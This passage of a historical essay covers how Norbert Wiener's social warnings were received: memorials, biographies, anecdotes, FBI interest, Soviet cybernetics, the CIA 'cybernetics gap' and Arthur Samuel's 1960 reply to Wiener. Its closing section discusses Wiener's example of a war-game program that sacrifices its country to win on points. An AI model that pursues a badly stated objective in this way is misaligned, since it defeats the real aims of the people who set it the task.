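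Levinson described the Wiener of *Cybernetics* as a "publicist, synthesizer, unifier, popularizer, prophet and philosopher," but he did not say what Wiener had prophesied. He never named *The Human Use of Human Beings* or *God and Golem, Inc.*, and he left out Wiener's refusal to do military work. He did discuss Wiener's politics before the United States entered the war, including his support for the Spanish Loyalists and for China against Japan, his rejection of Stalinism, and his help for colleagues escaping from Nazi Germany. Of the later work, Levinson said mainly that most of cybernetics was not mathematical.

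The Society's record of his writings was less selective. The *Bibliography of Norbert Wiener* (1966) fills the last eleven pages of the issue and includes his novel, *The Tempter*, which Levinson cites by its number there, 195.

The National Academy published Segal's memoir in 1992, 28 years after Wiener's death. Many of its 48 pages, which include the bibliography, cover functional integration and harmonic analysis, where Segal had continued Wiener's work himself. He wrote near the beginning that Wiener's philosophical and social ideas "influenced world culture," and later that Wiener felt a duty to society as a whole and that moral philosophy was one of his favourite late themes. These remarks take up only a few sentences and don't mention Wiener's warnings about unemployment or machines with badly chosen purposes. Segal's selected bibliography includes *The Human Use of Human Beings* but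 not *God and Golem, Inc.*, although the latter won the National Book Award for Science, Philosophy and Religion in 1965.

The Bulletin and the Academy wanted a record of Wiener's science and asked mathematicians to write it, so the omissions do not show that mathematicians despised his social writing. Still, a young mathematician who learned about Wiener from these two memorials would have known that he had views about society, but not what they were. Other people thought *God and Golem, Inc.* deserved the National Book Award, though the judges may partly have been honouring a man who had died the year before.

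### Reviewing the book or the man

Wiener's early reviewers often discussed what he had written. Père Dubarle, for example, imagined a governing machine in his review of *Cybernetics*. Gittleson's complaint about the inconsistency in *The Human Use of Human Beings* was also a criticism of the argument, and did not depend on Wiener's manners.

The philosopher Stephen Toulmin wrote more about the man in his essay "The Importance of Norbert Wiener," which opened the 24 September 1964 issue of The New York Review of Books, six months after Wiener's death. In the passages that Levinson quotes, Toulmin called him "the most peculiar American in my experience" and compared him with the English conductor Sir Thomas Beecham. Both were short, stout and short-sighted, talked in near-monologues, and put on an air of self-importance so extreme that it was "a joy to observe."

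Toulmin meant this kindly, and added that many of their barbs were penetrating. But he also thought they were never far from joking on these occasions, and a reader who believed that could enjoy Wiener's attacks on industrialists and generals without worrying about them. Levinson corrected Toulmin's portrayal of Wiener as a bon vivant, pointing out that he was a vegetarian with a Puritan moral outlook.

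Toulmin took cybernetics seriously and gave Wiener most of the credit for a "fundamental mathematical victory" that had turned the thinking machine from a contradiction in terms into a respectable idea. Levinson replied that cybernetics was probably too broad for anyone to demonstrate mathematically. Toulmin had also written that Wiener's reputation before the war was solid but unspectacular, which underrated the theorems for which mathematicians honoured him. The mathematician Peter Lax (1964) protested in a letter that "the very opposite of this is true."

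Jason Epstein, Wiener's friend and publisher, had a letter in the same issue of The New York Review of Books. He argued that Wiener had worked on one problem all his life, the search for order in apparently random activity. The wartime gun had to respond to an aircraft much as Wiener's mathematics had responded to a particle in Brownian motion. Epstein also described Wiener's horror of the heat death, the final state of the universe, with all temperatures equal and all organization gone. He wrote thoughtfully about Wiener's ideas but did not mention jobs, war games or wishes taken literally, even though *God and Golem, Inc.* had come out that year.

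### Who told the stories

Wiener was the first to publish much of what people later repeated about his private troubles. He said he wrote his two volumes of autobiography, *Ex-Prodigy* (1953) and *I Am a Mathematician* (1956), partly to reach "emotional peace" by understanding his past. He described his father's rages and his own obsession with death at fourteen, which began a depression that did not fully lift until he was nearly nineteen. He thought he should have failed his doctoral examination because he was so paralysed with fear. He wrote that early in his career he wanted to be "too dangerous to be ignored" if mathematicians would not welcome him.

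These books came out while he was warning the public about machines, so readers interested in his warnings could also read about his depressions. He had asked sixteen people to criticize the manuscript of *Ex-Prodigy*, and Levinson noticed that none of them was a mathematician. Levinson called the autobiography entirely honest but entirely subjective. For example, Wiener felt all his life that Harvard had treated him badly. Levinson replied that Harvard had given him two travelling fellowships and a year's assistantship, and that a Harvard professor had found him his job at MIT.

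An article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2015) argues that some of Wiener's biographers follow his own account of his life too closely. They present him as an overpressured child prodigy who became a peculiar mathematician at MIT, and the article suggests that this repeats a self-portrait Wiener had "carefully curated." The warning is useful, but "curated" is too strong for some of the material. Wiener described freezing in an examination, for example, which someone trying to look heroic would probably have left out.

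The comic stories circulated by word of mouth. I. E. Block, later the managing director of the Society for Industrial and Applied Mathematics, was a graduate student at Harvard in about 1950 and sat in on courses at MIT. He published several stories in *The Inner Turbulence of Genius*, beside a review by his fellow student Philip Davis (2005). In one, Wiener read a paper as he walked between classes, keeping one finger on the wall. If someone had left a classroom door open, he followed the wall in, around the room and out again. In another, he drove to a seminar at Brown University, forgot that he had driven, went home by train and reported the car stolen. Block warned that some were true and "others maybe not so true."

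The best-known story exists in at least two forms. In Block's version, Wiener stops to talk to a student on the way to lunch and afterwards asks which way he had been walking. The student points toward the dining room, and Wiener says he has not had lunch yet. In Segal's version, he asks a colleague, who points away from the dining room, and Wiener concludes that he has already eaten. Segal says it happened more than once, so both versions could be true, but storytellers also swap characters and reverse endings when they retell a joke.

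Lamm explains in *Theoreticians as Professional Outsiders* that such jokes spread because people learn tales about the heroes and eccentrics of mathematics as they become mathematicians. A student could therefore hear about the lunch before reading any of Wiener's work on harmonic analysis or automation. Lamm adds that mathematicians told many stories about John von Neumann too. Block describes a meeting at which von Neumann talked to himself while the other speakers spoke, Nicolas Rashevsky stroked a forked red beard, and Wiener slept. Von Neumann still had no difficulty getting people to listen to him, so funny stories did not by themselves discredit a mathematician.

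Levinson, who had known Wiener for many years, described his moods in the memorial issue two years after Wiener's death. Before the war, Wiener would greet colleagues with "Tell me, am I slipping?" A plain denial was not enough, and he expected them to praise whatever research he then described. One young MIT instructor found these meetings so draining that he would hurry off to a psychiatrist, whose five-dollar fee he could not afford. Freeman Dyson wrote in The New York Review of Books that colleagues and students who valued their time learned to hide when they saw Wiener coming, though they respected his achievements and knowledge.

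Levinson also told stories that reflect better on Wiener. While still studying electrical engineering, Levinson found a gap in a proof in one of Wiener's manuscripts and wrote a lemma to close it. Wiener typed out the lemma, put Levinson's name on it and sent it to a journal. Over the next five years, he visited Levinson's parents, who were immigrant workers, several times to reassure them about their son's future. Arthur Winston, an electrical engineer, recalled in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2017) that Wiener had an ego and liked to talk about his ideas, but was good at giving credit to students and colleagues. These stories are less amusing than the one about lunch, and probably spread less widely.

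### Whether his manner cost him a hearing

The most direct evidence that scientists discounted Wiener's warnings because of his personality comes from Steve Heims, his first biographer. For several years Heims asked mathematicians and scientists what they thought of Wiener's concern with society and the uses of technology. They typically replied that Wiener was a great mathematician but an eccentric, and that they didn't take him seriously on society and the responsibility of scientists. *Norbert Wiener and the Counter-Tradition to the Dream of Mastery* (Technology and Society, 2017), by the journalist Doug Hill, quotes the typical reply: "I just couldn't take him seriously."

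Heims summarized many conversations without giving names or numbers, and he admired Wiener's politics, so his picture of the complacent scientist may be a little too simple. But he had put the question to scientists over several years, so he was in a good position to know. The typical reply gives two reasons for ignoring Wiener, that he was odd and that society was outside his field. The second reason would have applied equally to a conventional mathematician.

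People who found Wiener odd still called him a great mathematician. A mathematician can check a proof without knowing whether its author talks too much, but nobody in 1950 could check whether automatic factories would cause a depression. On such questions listeners have to rely partly on the speaker's judgment, and a man known for walking round classrooms with his finger on the wall may seem to have little of it. This would explain why his manner mattered more when he spoke about society. His manner is a weaker excuse for ignoring his 1960 article, because anyone could check its argument step by step, and its subjects, delays in feedback and machines that learn, were within his field.

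Other evidence suggests that mathematicians minded Wiener's change of subject more than his personality. He gave the Society's Gibbs Lecture at Columbia University on 28 November 1949. Davis, sitting in the front row, expected something like harmonic analysis, but Wiener paced and talked about feedback in artificial limbs, and Davis does not recall him writing any equations. Halfway through, someone in the gallery called out, "Wiener, where's the mathematics?", presumably objecting to the subject rather than the pacing. Wiener ignored him.

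Davis admits that he and his fellow students thought Wiener a "laughable eccentric." In the spring of 1950, he and Block watched Wiener stop in the middle of writing an integral to rail against the rubbish in the newspapers. Students who had come to learn mathematics could easily have seen his social opinions as another of his peculiarities. Davis later changed his mind, and by 2005 he thought that society had still not found a way to heed Wiener's warnings.

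Named readers who rejected Wiener's warnings usually gave reasons unrelated to his behaviour. John McCarthy called him inclined to pontificate and did not want him as a guru, but his objection to the forecast about factories concerned pattern matching. Winston mentioned Wiener's ego but considered separately whether he had been right to worry about jobs. He concluded that new work had largely replaced the jobs lost to machines, though often at lower wages. An annotated reading list on the web, *Norbert Wiener (1894–1964)*, faults his predictions because automation had not yet caused mass unemployment, but adds that his heart was in the right place. Technology and Society's *Reintroducing Wiener Channeling Norbert in the 21st Century* reports that people at the time thought his statement about automation was overblown.

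Wiener's fame as a mathematician probably won him a better hearing from some listeners. Lax thought that his eminence in mathematics had "undoubtedly disposed" people in other fields to treat his contributions with great respect. Lax was referring to cybernetics rather than social criticism, but the editors and business managers who asked Wiener about automation also knew him as a famous scientist. Dyson writes that Wiener went on lecture tours in India, where Nehru received him personally, and advised the government there on industrial policy. His standing may have won him audiences that a sociologist with the same opinions would not have had, though it may also have lost him the attention of some scientists who had met him at MIT.

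### Three biographies

Heims published the first biography in 1980 and set Wiener's life beside von Neumann's. Dyson thought that Heims had reduced the two lives to a contest of good and evil, in which von Neumann used science for war and Wiener used it for peace. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, Heims replied that this could plausibly describe only one of his themes, the two men's attitudes to the nuclear arms race. He pointed to his chapter on their shared interest in biology and his account of their plan, early in 1945, for a postwar centre that would combine engineering and neurology. Heims had also found in the archives, and quoted, von Neumann's long letter of November 1946 about the brain, which Dyson had implied he missed.

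Heims won this exchange on the facts, but Dyson was right that Heims made his own opinions very visible. Heims said he did so deliberately, so that readers could recognize his bias and disagree. His book is very valuable to anyone interested in Wiener's warnings because it treats Wiener's politics as a serious part of his life, which neither Levinson nor Segal did.

Masani, who had worked with Wiener on prediction in the 1950s, published a biography of him in 1990. Dyson considered it the best of the three biographies as scholarship and the only one to show Wiener as a working mathematician. Masani admired Wiener's proofs and evidently took his social criticism seriously too, giving a whole chapter to the second industrial revolution, with sections on the labour movement and on Wiener's economic ideas.

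Conway and Siegelman spent eight years on *Dark Hero of the Information Age*, which focuses on Wiener's personality and includes his break with McCulloch. Davis found that they described Wiener's psychological ups and downs in "almost embarrassing detail." He recommended their book to learn about Wiener as a person and Masani's for the formulas. MIT Technology Review's *Cybernought* (2005) was much harsher, judging Conway and Siegelman unable to think deeply or write well.

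Reviewers of the book speculated about what had been wrong with Wiener. Dyson suggested manic depression, and Davis wondered about Asperger's syndrome. Neither was a psychiatrist, and both were guessing from a biography, though Davis also drew on memories of lectures 55 years earlier. MIT Technology Review recalled that Wiener could pick his nose while lecturing, but it also praised his determination to behave ethically and said that people who knew his work still admired him for it.

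An account can dwell on Wiener's troubles without weakening his warnings. Hill, who relied heavily on both Heims and Conway and Siegelman, called Wiener difficult and unpleasant in many respects, but also a hero. In Hill's view, Wiener saw what was wrong with conventional opinion because he had never belonged among the people who held it, and he could say so because he had no place in their establishment to lose. This overlooks Wiener's prizes, vice-presidency and professorship. By the time he began to warn people about machines, he had belonged to that establishment for years and had resigned from part of it by choice.

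## FBI surveillance and the Soviet embrace of cybernetics

The FBI watched Wiener because of his politics. The official Soviet press denounced cybernetics as a fraud in the early 1950s, but by 1961 the Communist Party had written it into its programme. This alarmed a group of CIA analysts, whose leader told President Kennedy's advisers that the Soviet Union was counting on cybernetics to win the Cold War. Hardly anyone in either government seems to have discussed the dangers that Wiener thought machines would bring.

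### What is known of the FBI file

Slava Gerovitch, a historian of Soviet cybernetics, writes in Baltic Worlds' *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (2009) that Wiener's pacifism after Hiroshima brought him under "close FBI watch" and cast suspicion on his ideas. He cites no document for this and does not say when the surveillance began or what the FBI recorded. Dean's review of Conway and Siegelman's biography, quoted in the Cybernetics Society's *Recent Reviews of "Dark Hero of the Information Age"*, instead attributes the "unwelcome government attention" Wiener received in the 1950s to his interest in Soviet cybernetics.

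The two reasons for the FBI's interest in Wiener, his refusal to do military work and his interest in Soviet cybernetics, probably apply to different years. Soviet cybernetics did not yet exist when his refusal became public in January 1947. The Soviet press attacked the subject until the mid-1950s, so an American's promotion of it would have been an unlikely sign of Soviet sympathy. Wiener's friendship with Dirk Struik, a Marxist in the MIT mathematics department, is another possible reason. Gerovitch quotes Struik on Wiener's politics but does not connect Struik with the FBI's interest in Wiener.

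The file itself might settle the question, but it is hard to find. In *Dr. Norbert Wiener (FBI)*, the journalist JPat Brown (2018) published his request for the Bureau's files on Wiener and the result, "No Responsive Documents." Brown had asked for "preprocessed" files, presumably those already prepared for release, so others may have existed. The Black Vault's *Document Archive*, an online collection of government records, has FBI files on dozens of scientists but none on Wiener. Some files may be missing because the FBI destroyed them. The Bureau told the site's owner that it had destroyed its files on the engineer John G. Trump and some records that may have concerned the chemist Glenn Seaborg.

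Many scientists had FBI files, and not all were dissenters. The Black Vault has 110 pages on John von Neumann, who worked on weapons, 331 on Wernher von Braun, who built missiles for the Army, and at least 340 on Margaret Mead, who attended the Macy conferences. According to LSE's *Book Review* (2019) of a collection of such files that Brown co-edited, the Bureau was usually more interested in scientists' political beliefs and foreign connections than in their research. Many of the files are mundane, and they often reflect "the ignorance, the malice or simply the limited understanding of their sources." If Wiener's file was similar, it would be better evidence of the Bureau's fears than of his activities.

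There is no sign that the government punished Wiener. Officials let him travel to Paris in 1951, to Mexico that winter, and later to India and Moscow. MIT kept him as a professor until he retired, and President Johnson gave him a medal. The government hurt J. Robert Oppenheimer most by taking away his security clearance, but Wiener refused military work and had no use for one. Officials could still have quietly left him off a committee or advised against inviting him somewhere, but that kind of harm is hard to trace, and nobody has produced an example.

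### Denunciation and defence

In the early 1950s Soviet journals and newspapers called cybernetics "a modish pseudo-science" and "a reactionary imperialist utopia." Gerovitch's essay in Baltic Worlds describes several lines of attack. Philosophers accused cybernetics of idealism, which treats mind as more basic than matter, and of mechanism, which treats living things as machines. Official Marxist philosophy rejected both. Other critics called it a theory for replacing strikers with obedient machines, or said its supporters wanted to replace soldiers, who had consciences, with "indifferent metallic monsters." The charges were not very consistent, since a pseudo-science would have been little use for building the automated weapons that critics also said it was for.

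Two of these charges came close to Wiener's own warnings. He had written to the head of the auto workers' union about what automatic factories would do to workers, and he had refused to help build guided missiles, so the critics were accusing him of wanting what he was trying to prevent. Most of them may have copied each other without reading *Cybernetics*. *Russian Scandals* (Gerovitch, 2001) takes its title from a parlour game in which players whisper a story to one another until it has changed beyond recognition. Gerovitch's later history of the field, *From Newspeak to Cyberspeak*, includes a section on the "serial reproduction" of criticism.

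Stalin died in 1953, and the campaign against cybernetics faded as Nikita Khrushchev relaxed controls on science. In 1955 the mathematicians Sergei Sobolev and Aleksei Lyapunov and the computer specialist Anatoly Kitov published a defence of the field. In *Soviet Cybernetics*, Flores (2022) introduces a translation of the article, calling the original the first positive coverage of cybernetics in the Soviet scientific press and naming Kitov as its main author.

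Gerovitch distinguishes two ways of defending cybernetics, one in "newspeak" and one on military grounds. Computing Reviews explains that he uses "newspeak" to mean the official language in which people had to justify any public undertaking, with terms such as "materialism" and "reactionary" that could praise or condemn almost anything. A scientist who wanted to work on cybernetics could argue that it was properly materialist, or that the armed forces needed it. Critics had already partly conceded the military argument by saying that the capitalists were using cybernetics to make weapons. Neither defence required agreeing with Wiener about unemployment or war, and the military one would have appalled him.

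Many Soviet scientists also welcomed cybernetics because it offered a technical vocabulary, borrowed from computers, that did not sound like ideology. Followers of the agronomist Trofim Lysenko had suppressed genetics under Stalin, and geneticists could now return to it under the name "biological cybernetics." Linguists and physiologists who disagreed with the approved schools in their fields used cybernetics in much the same way. These uses partly explain why the Soviet version of the field became so much broader than Wiener's.

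### Wiener in Moscow

Wiener visited Moscow in 1960. According to Dyson in The New York Review of Books, Soviet officials honoured him as lavishly as his Indian hosts had, but he was less comfortable among them. He argued there that political doctrine should not restrict scientists. Dyson adds that Wiener thought Marxism as destructive of human values as the ideology of free-market capitalism, but does not say whether Wiener told his hosts this. The Soviet government ignored his plea and went on supporting cybernetics.

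Wiener had long criticized both the United States and the Soviet Union. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* he wrote that it was "no accident that Russia has had its Berias and that we have our McCarthys," referring to Stalin's police chief and the American senator. Struik summed up his politics as "plague on both your houses." Cybernetics also gave Wiener a reason to object to censorship. He thought societies had very little homeostasis, the process by which a body uses feedback to keep conditions such as its temperature steady. Of the forces working against it, he considered control of the means of communication "the most effective and most important." For example, if officials may report only good harvests, the government will hear of a bad one too late to buy grain.

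Many of the scientists who heard about his plea probably welcomed it. They had been using cybernetics for years to get away from Stalinist doctrine, and a famous foreigner was now telling their government that they were right. The plea did less good in the long run. According to a summary of Gerovitch's *From Newspeak to Cyberspeak* (2004), the language of cybernetics eventually merged with the official language into what he calls "CyberNewspeak," and cybernetics became part of the ideology.

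In the summer of 1960 Moscow also hosted the first congress of the International Federation of Automatic Control. Edward Feigenbaum, then at Berkeley and later a leading researcher in artificial intelligence, was one of 135 American visitors. In *Soviet Cybernetics and Computer Sciences, 1960*, he reported that the welcoming speeches were so loaded with propaganda that they embarrassed the Western delegates. A Soviet Deputy Premier spoke about the problems that automation would bring to "certain societies," including unemployment, the need to re-educate workers and the strain of moving them. Feigenbaum does not report that the Deputy Premier mentioned Wiener, but the speech was close to Wiener's standard warning. It left out the Soviet Union, which turned the warning into a reason for feeling superior. Wiener had made no such exception, and expected trouble wherever people used machines for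 bad purposes.

It was also hard to talk freely at the congress. The organizers put the foreigners in one hotel and the Soviet delegates in several others, which they would not name. Institutes that were not on the official tours turned visitors away, even some with written invitations from the director. Feigenbaum still met several Soviet specialists, and judged that their computer research was not far behind the West's. He described Lyapunov, who co-wrote the 1955 defence, as "the Norbert Wiener of Russian cybernetics." He meant this as high praise and expected American computer scientists to understand it that way.

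### Machines of communism

In October 1961 the Soviet Academy of Sciences published *Cybernetics in the Service of Communism*, in time for the Twenty-Second Party Congress. Kitov contributed a chapter that treated the whole economy as "a complex cybernetic system" of interconnected control loops. He and others wanted regional computer centres to collect economic data, process it and send it back to the planners. A network would eventually join the centres into one automated system for controlling the national economy.

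A hypothetical example shows what the planners hoped to gain from computers. Suppose the country needs 110 units of steel each quarter but makes only 100, and the planners add 5 units every quarter as long as their latest report shows a shortage. If the report covers the quarter that has just ended, output rises to 105, then to 110, and stays there. If the report is three quarters old, it still shows a shortage after the shortage has ended, and output climbs to 120 before the planners stop. Computers could make the reports arrive sooner but could not make them accurate, and a factory manager who wanted a bonus had a motive to inflate his figures.

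The congress adopted a new Party programme that listed cybernetics among the sciences that would help build communism and promised wide use of electronic computers in industry, transport, planning and management. The press began to call computers "machines of communism." Aksel Berg, an admiral and engineer who chaired the Academy's council on cybernetics, wrote in 1962 that computers would solve "the problem of continuous optimal planning and control."

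Wiener's doubts about applying his mathematics to social statistics were also a reason to doubt Kitov's network. The Soviet enthusiasts drew on Wiener's vocabulary and prestige, but the network would have been a step toward Père Dubarle's governing machine, which Wiener had warned against.

They did not get far. Soviet officials saw that computers might take decisions away from them and delayed the reform with repeated reviews until it stopped. The Central Economic Mathematical Institute, founded in Moscow in 1963 to design the national system, had a few crowded rooms and no computer. It received its first computer in 1967, a slow and unreliable machine that it had to install in a local high school. Its first network consisted of two machines. When its economists asked the Ministry of Defence to share the network that the armed forces were building, the ministry replied that if they cooperated,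 "neither of us will get any money."

### The alarm in Washington

American analysts interpreted the enthusiasm for cybernetics in Soviet books and speeches as government policy. One American reviewer of *Cybernetics in the Service of Communism* suggested that Khrushchev might have been thinking partly of cybernetics when he threatened to "bury" the West. The CIA set up a special branch to study the subject. In August 1961 the agency's senior research staff reported that the Soviets were ready to apply cybernetic control to "the shaping of society as a whole."

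On 15 October 1962 John J. Ford, who led the CIA's task force on Soviet cybernetics, spoke on the subject at the home of Defense Secretary Robert McNamara, to an audience that included Attorney General Robert Kennedy. News that the Soviets had put missiles in Cuba interrupted the talk. Two days later Ford sent a summary to Arthur Schlesinger Jr., a historian on President Kennedy's staff. The CIA had no official position on Soviet cybernetics, so he wrote as a private citizen. He said that the Communist countries had a joint programme to win the Cold War through cybernetics, while the United States had "neither a program, nor a philosophy" for developing it.

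On 20 October, during the missile crisis, Schlesinger wrote to Robert Kennedy that the Soviets' commitment to cybernetics would give them "a tremendous advantage." He predicted that by 1970 they might have whole groups of factories under feedback control, run by "self-teaching computers." He concluded that "we are finished" if the Americans kept neglecting cybernetics.

More than two years earlier, Wiener had warned in an article in *Science* about the danger of giving learning machines control over important decisions. Schlesinger worried about who would have the machines first. In the passages Gerovitch quotes, he does not ask whether a self-teaching computer in charge of a group of factories would do what its owners wanted. If Wiener was right, the Soviet Union was preparing to take a serious risk with its own economy, which might have reassured a strategist.

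In November President Kennedy asked his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, to look into it. Wiesner had run RLE when Wiener cut off McCulloch's group, and he regarded Wiener as his mentor. He set up a panel chaired by Walter Rosenblith, another old acquaintance of Wiener's from RLE. Its members included Peter Elias, the psychologist George Miller, the mathematician John Tukey and the economists Leonid Hurwicz and Kenneth Arrow. Gerovitch does not name Wiener as a member. Leaving out the founder of cybernetics was probably not a slight, because the panel's job was to judge Soviet computing and economics, which several members knew better than he did.

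Wiesner thought the idea of a cybernetics gap "ridiculous in the extreme." Arrow was just as sceptical. He said Soviet mathematical planning amounted to no more than what American corporations already did for themselves, and that nobody had worked out how to use the data the Soviets were collecting. Gerovitch presents this as the panel's view, but the letter he cites is dated 1 November 1962, almost four weeks before Kennedy asked for a panel, so Arrow was giving his own opinion. Herbert Simon, who also took part, recalled in his memoirs that the panel had reported the CIA's document to be "a fairy story." The panel met several times in 1963 and stopped after Kennedy's assassination and Wiesner's resignation. In 1964 Wiesner went to the Soviet Union to see for himself, and the only modern automated factory he could find was a champagne bottling plant.

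The CIA continued its warnings in a 1964 report, which claimed that the Soviets had already chosen a site in Moscow for the centre of their automated economic system. Two years later, another report identified 350 computer centres that might become part of a national network. But few of these centres had more than one computer, and all of Lithuania had nine in 1968. Ford made his case publicly at a Georgetown University conference in November 1964, and an Air Force commander later warned that Moscow might impose a computerized system on Americans.

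### Suspicion, money and the warnings

Gerovitch argues that the scare had two opposite effects on American cybernetics: it drew officials' attention to computers and their users, and it made the word "cybernetics" politically suspect. The evidence for the first effect is mostly that events happened at about the right time. From 1963 the Defense Department's research agency, ARPA, funded artificial intelligence at MIT lavishly. Marvin Minsky remembered that "it was heaven," because he never had to choose between projects. J. C. R. Licklider, the psychologist who ran the programme, had been a "faithful adherent" of Wiener's weekly discussions, and he divided his time between ARPA and Wiesner's office. But the armed services had been paying for computers since the 1940s, and Licklider had his own reasons for wanting better ones. Simon, who was in a position to know, joked that the panel's honesty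 had cost artificial intelligence a fortune.

The evidence for the second effect is weaker. It comes mainly from Heinz von Foerster, whose laboratory at the University of Illinois depended on grants for cybernetics. He recalled that officials "wanted to chase out cybernetics as fast as they could," then added that they had neglected it rather than suppressed it. Neglect has other explanations. Engineers had largely dropped the word "cybernetics" by the end of the 1950s because it had become too vague. John McCarthy avoided it in 1955, six years before the Party programme, so the scare cannot have been his reason. Triclot thinks politics helped separate artificial intelligence from cybernetics in the mid-1950s, but the politics he has in mind is Wiener's opposition to military science, not Wiener's popularity in Moscow.

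The Soviet embrace of cybernetics led some Americans to want more of it at home. The American Society for Cybernetics began in 1964, when Ford and the CIA were still warning that the United States had fallen behind. The timing suggests that official interest helped the society get started, though the society also gave scientists from different fields a place to meet, as the Macy conferences once had. It did little to help Wiener, who died in March of that year.

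Neither the FBI's surveillance nor the Soviet praise is known to have changed how anyone judged Wiener's warnings. The FBI did not publish what it collected, so its suspicions could have reached readers only through gossip or official action, and there is no record of either. The scientists who told Steve Heims that they could not take Wiener seriously typically called him eccentric, not disloyal. Soviet praise was public, and an American who heard a Deputy Premier lecture "certain societies" about unemployment could plausibly have become less willing to hear about it from Wiener, but no American reviewer or official is on record as having made the connection.

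Official interest could have helped Wiener's warnings if anyone in Washington had connected them with the machines that Ford and Schlesinger described. In February 1964, a month after Johnson awarded Wiener his medal, the CIA sent a secret report on Soviet cybernetics to a hundred people in the Defense Department, the Atomic Energy Commission and other agencies. Some of the recipients worked for the agencies responsible for nuclear weapons, which Wiener feared learning machines might one day help to launch. The report listed the planned Soviet computer network as a strategic threat to the United States. Gerovitch mentions no discussion in it of whether the network might endanger the people who built it.

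## Arthur Samuel's 1960 reply to the argument itself

The officials who worried about Soviet cybernetics seem not to have asked whether learning machines might endanger their owners. Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer whose checkers program Wiener had used as evidence in *Science* in May 1960, considered this and thought the machines posed no such danger. His reply, which he called a refutation, appeared in the same journal on 16 September. Samuel addressed Wiener's argument directly, and he knew the program far better than Wiener did.

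### Samuel and his checkers program

Samuel joined IBM's laboratory in Poughkeepsie, New York, in 1949 and worked on the 701, the company's first stored-program computer. According to the Centre for Computing History's *Arthur Lee Samuel*, the machine kept its memory as charged spots on the screens of cathode ray tubes. Samuel raised the number of bits stored from the usual 512 to 2,048. He completed his first checkers program on the 701. Before the first demonstration, IBM's president, Thomas J. Watson Sr., predicted that it would raise the company's stock price by 15 points, and it did.

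Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, an article in Fortune, put the number of choices in a game of checkers at 10⁴⁰. A machine that examined a billion of them every second would need about 3 × 10²³ years. Samuel's program therefore looked only a few moves ahead and then scored each resulting position by the kind of weighted sum that Wiener had described,

score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃ + …,

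where each f measures a feature of the position and each w is its weight.

The following invented example has three features. Let f₁ be the program's lead in pieces, f₂ its lead in available moves (mobility), and f₃ its lead in pieces at the centre of the board. Their weights start at 10, 1 and 1. The program can play move A, which captures a piece but leaves its other pieces cramped, or move B, which captures nothing. The opponent has two possible replies to each.

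| Position | f₁ pieces | f₂ mobility | f₃ centre | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After move A | 1 | −3 | −2 | 5 |
| After A and the first reply | 1 | −1 | −1 | 8 |
| After A and the second reply | 0 | −3 | −2 | −5 |
| After move B | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| After B and the first reply | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| After B and the second reply | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The program plays B, although A looks better at first, by 5 to 3. A sensible opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the program, so A is worth −5 and B is worth 2.

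The program can also learn from the difference. By looking ahead, it calculated that its first estimate of A was 10 points too high, without anyone supplying the right answer. A rule simpler than Samuel's changes each weight by 0.05 × error × feature. The error is −10, so the weight on mobility rises by 0.05 × (−10) × (−3) = 1.5, to 2.5, and the weight on the centre rises by 1, to 2. Suppose the weight on pieces stays at 10, so that winning them always raises the score. Without looking ahead, the program would now score A at 10 − 7.5 − 4 = −1.5 and B at 7, so it would choose B. It would also use the new weights in positions it had never encountered.

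Samuel's program also learned by storing positions and their scores. If a stored score came from a three-move search, and the program reached that position at the end of another three-move search, it was in effect looking six moves ahead.

In the abstract of his paper on these experiments, Samuel reported that a computer could learn in 8 or 10 hours of machine-playing time to play better than the person who wrote its program. Wiener had given the time as 10 to 20 hours. The program started with the rules, "a sense of direction" and a list of features that was both redundant and incomplete. Nobody specified the correct weights, or even whether each feature was good or bad for the player who had it.

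It is less clear how strong the program became. In 1964, Burck wrote that it consistently beat Samuel, while Wiener wrote that Samuel could beat it again after a little more practice. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* calls the program a milestone but says that it did not live up to the claims made for it. Many researchers wrongly concluded that checkers was solved and largely ignored the game for more than 25 years. Wiener and Samuel were therefore arguing about a program that had beaten an ordinary player, and both drew very general conclusions from it.

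### Nothing comes out that nobody put in

Samuel defended the belief that Wiener had set out to refute, that a machine can put out only what people have put into it. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reprints the main passage of his reply. He allowed for an occasional malfunction, but wrote that a machine "is not a genie, it does not work by magic," and has no will. He argued that any intentions it seems to have are either the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions" that it derives from them by rules the programmer specified.

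Samuel still expected a great deal from machines. Burck reported that he expected programs to modify their own rules, and then the way they modified them, and one machine to design a more powerful one. But in Samuel's view, no machine could do this until a person had shown it how. He wrote in the reply that anyone who thought otherwise must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

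Samuel was right that a computer's output follows from its program and data, but the programmer may not know the output beforehand or approve of it. Someone who types 7,919 × 6,841 into a computer has in one sense "put in" the answer, 54,173,879, because it follows from the two numbers, but he doesn't know it until the machine prints it. The new weight of 2.5 for mobility in the example above likewise follows from the program and the game, though nobody chose it or knew it beforehand. Wiener's argument required only that the programmer not know the output in time.

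Samuel's condition that someone must first show the machine how to proceed is also easy to meet. He had shown his program how to learn, and that was enough for it to outplay him. Burck quotes him as saying that instructing a machine in intelligence seems to require a higher order of intelligence, "or at least of understanding," than the machine is to simulate. His own experience supports only the part about understanding, since he had to know how to make his program improve but did not have to play checkers better than it did.

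People could disagree with Samuel without believing in magic. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who wrote the Logic Theorist, told Burck that man is no more or less determinate than a computer, and they would probably have readily accepted the second of Samuel's alternatives. Wiener did not have to choose either one, because he and his colleagues had defined purpose in 1943 without referring to a mind, so that a torpedo could have a purpose.

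Samuel's denial that machines have a will does weaken some of Wiener's illustrations. Wiener had suggested that as machines became more efficient, they brought closer the catastrophe foreseen by the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler, in which machines would dominate people. Wiener's clever slaves, and the genie who has vowed to kill the fisherman, have wishes of their own, and he had given no reason to think that a checkers program did. A reader who took these comparisons to be Wiener's main argument could reasonably have thought that Samuel had won.

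### Badly stated purposes and fast machines

Wiener's main argument concerned machines that carry out a purpose their makers have stated badly, and a machine needs no will to do that. One example is his war-game program, which sacrifices the country to win on points. In Samuel's terms, that sacrifice is a subsidiary intention, which the program derives from the purpose its officers gave it, by rules they accepted. The officers lose the country even though the program has added nothing to what they put in.

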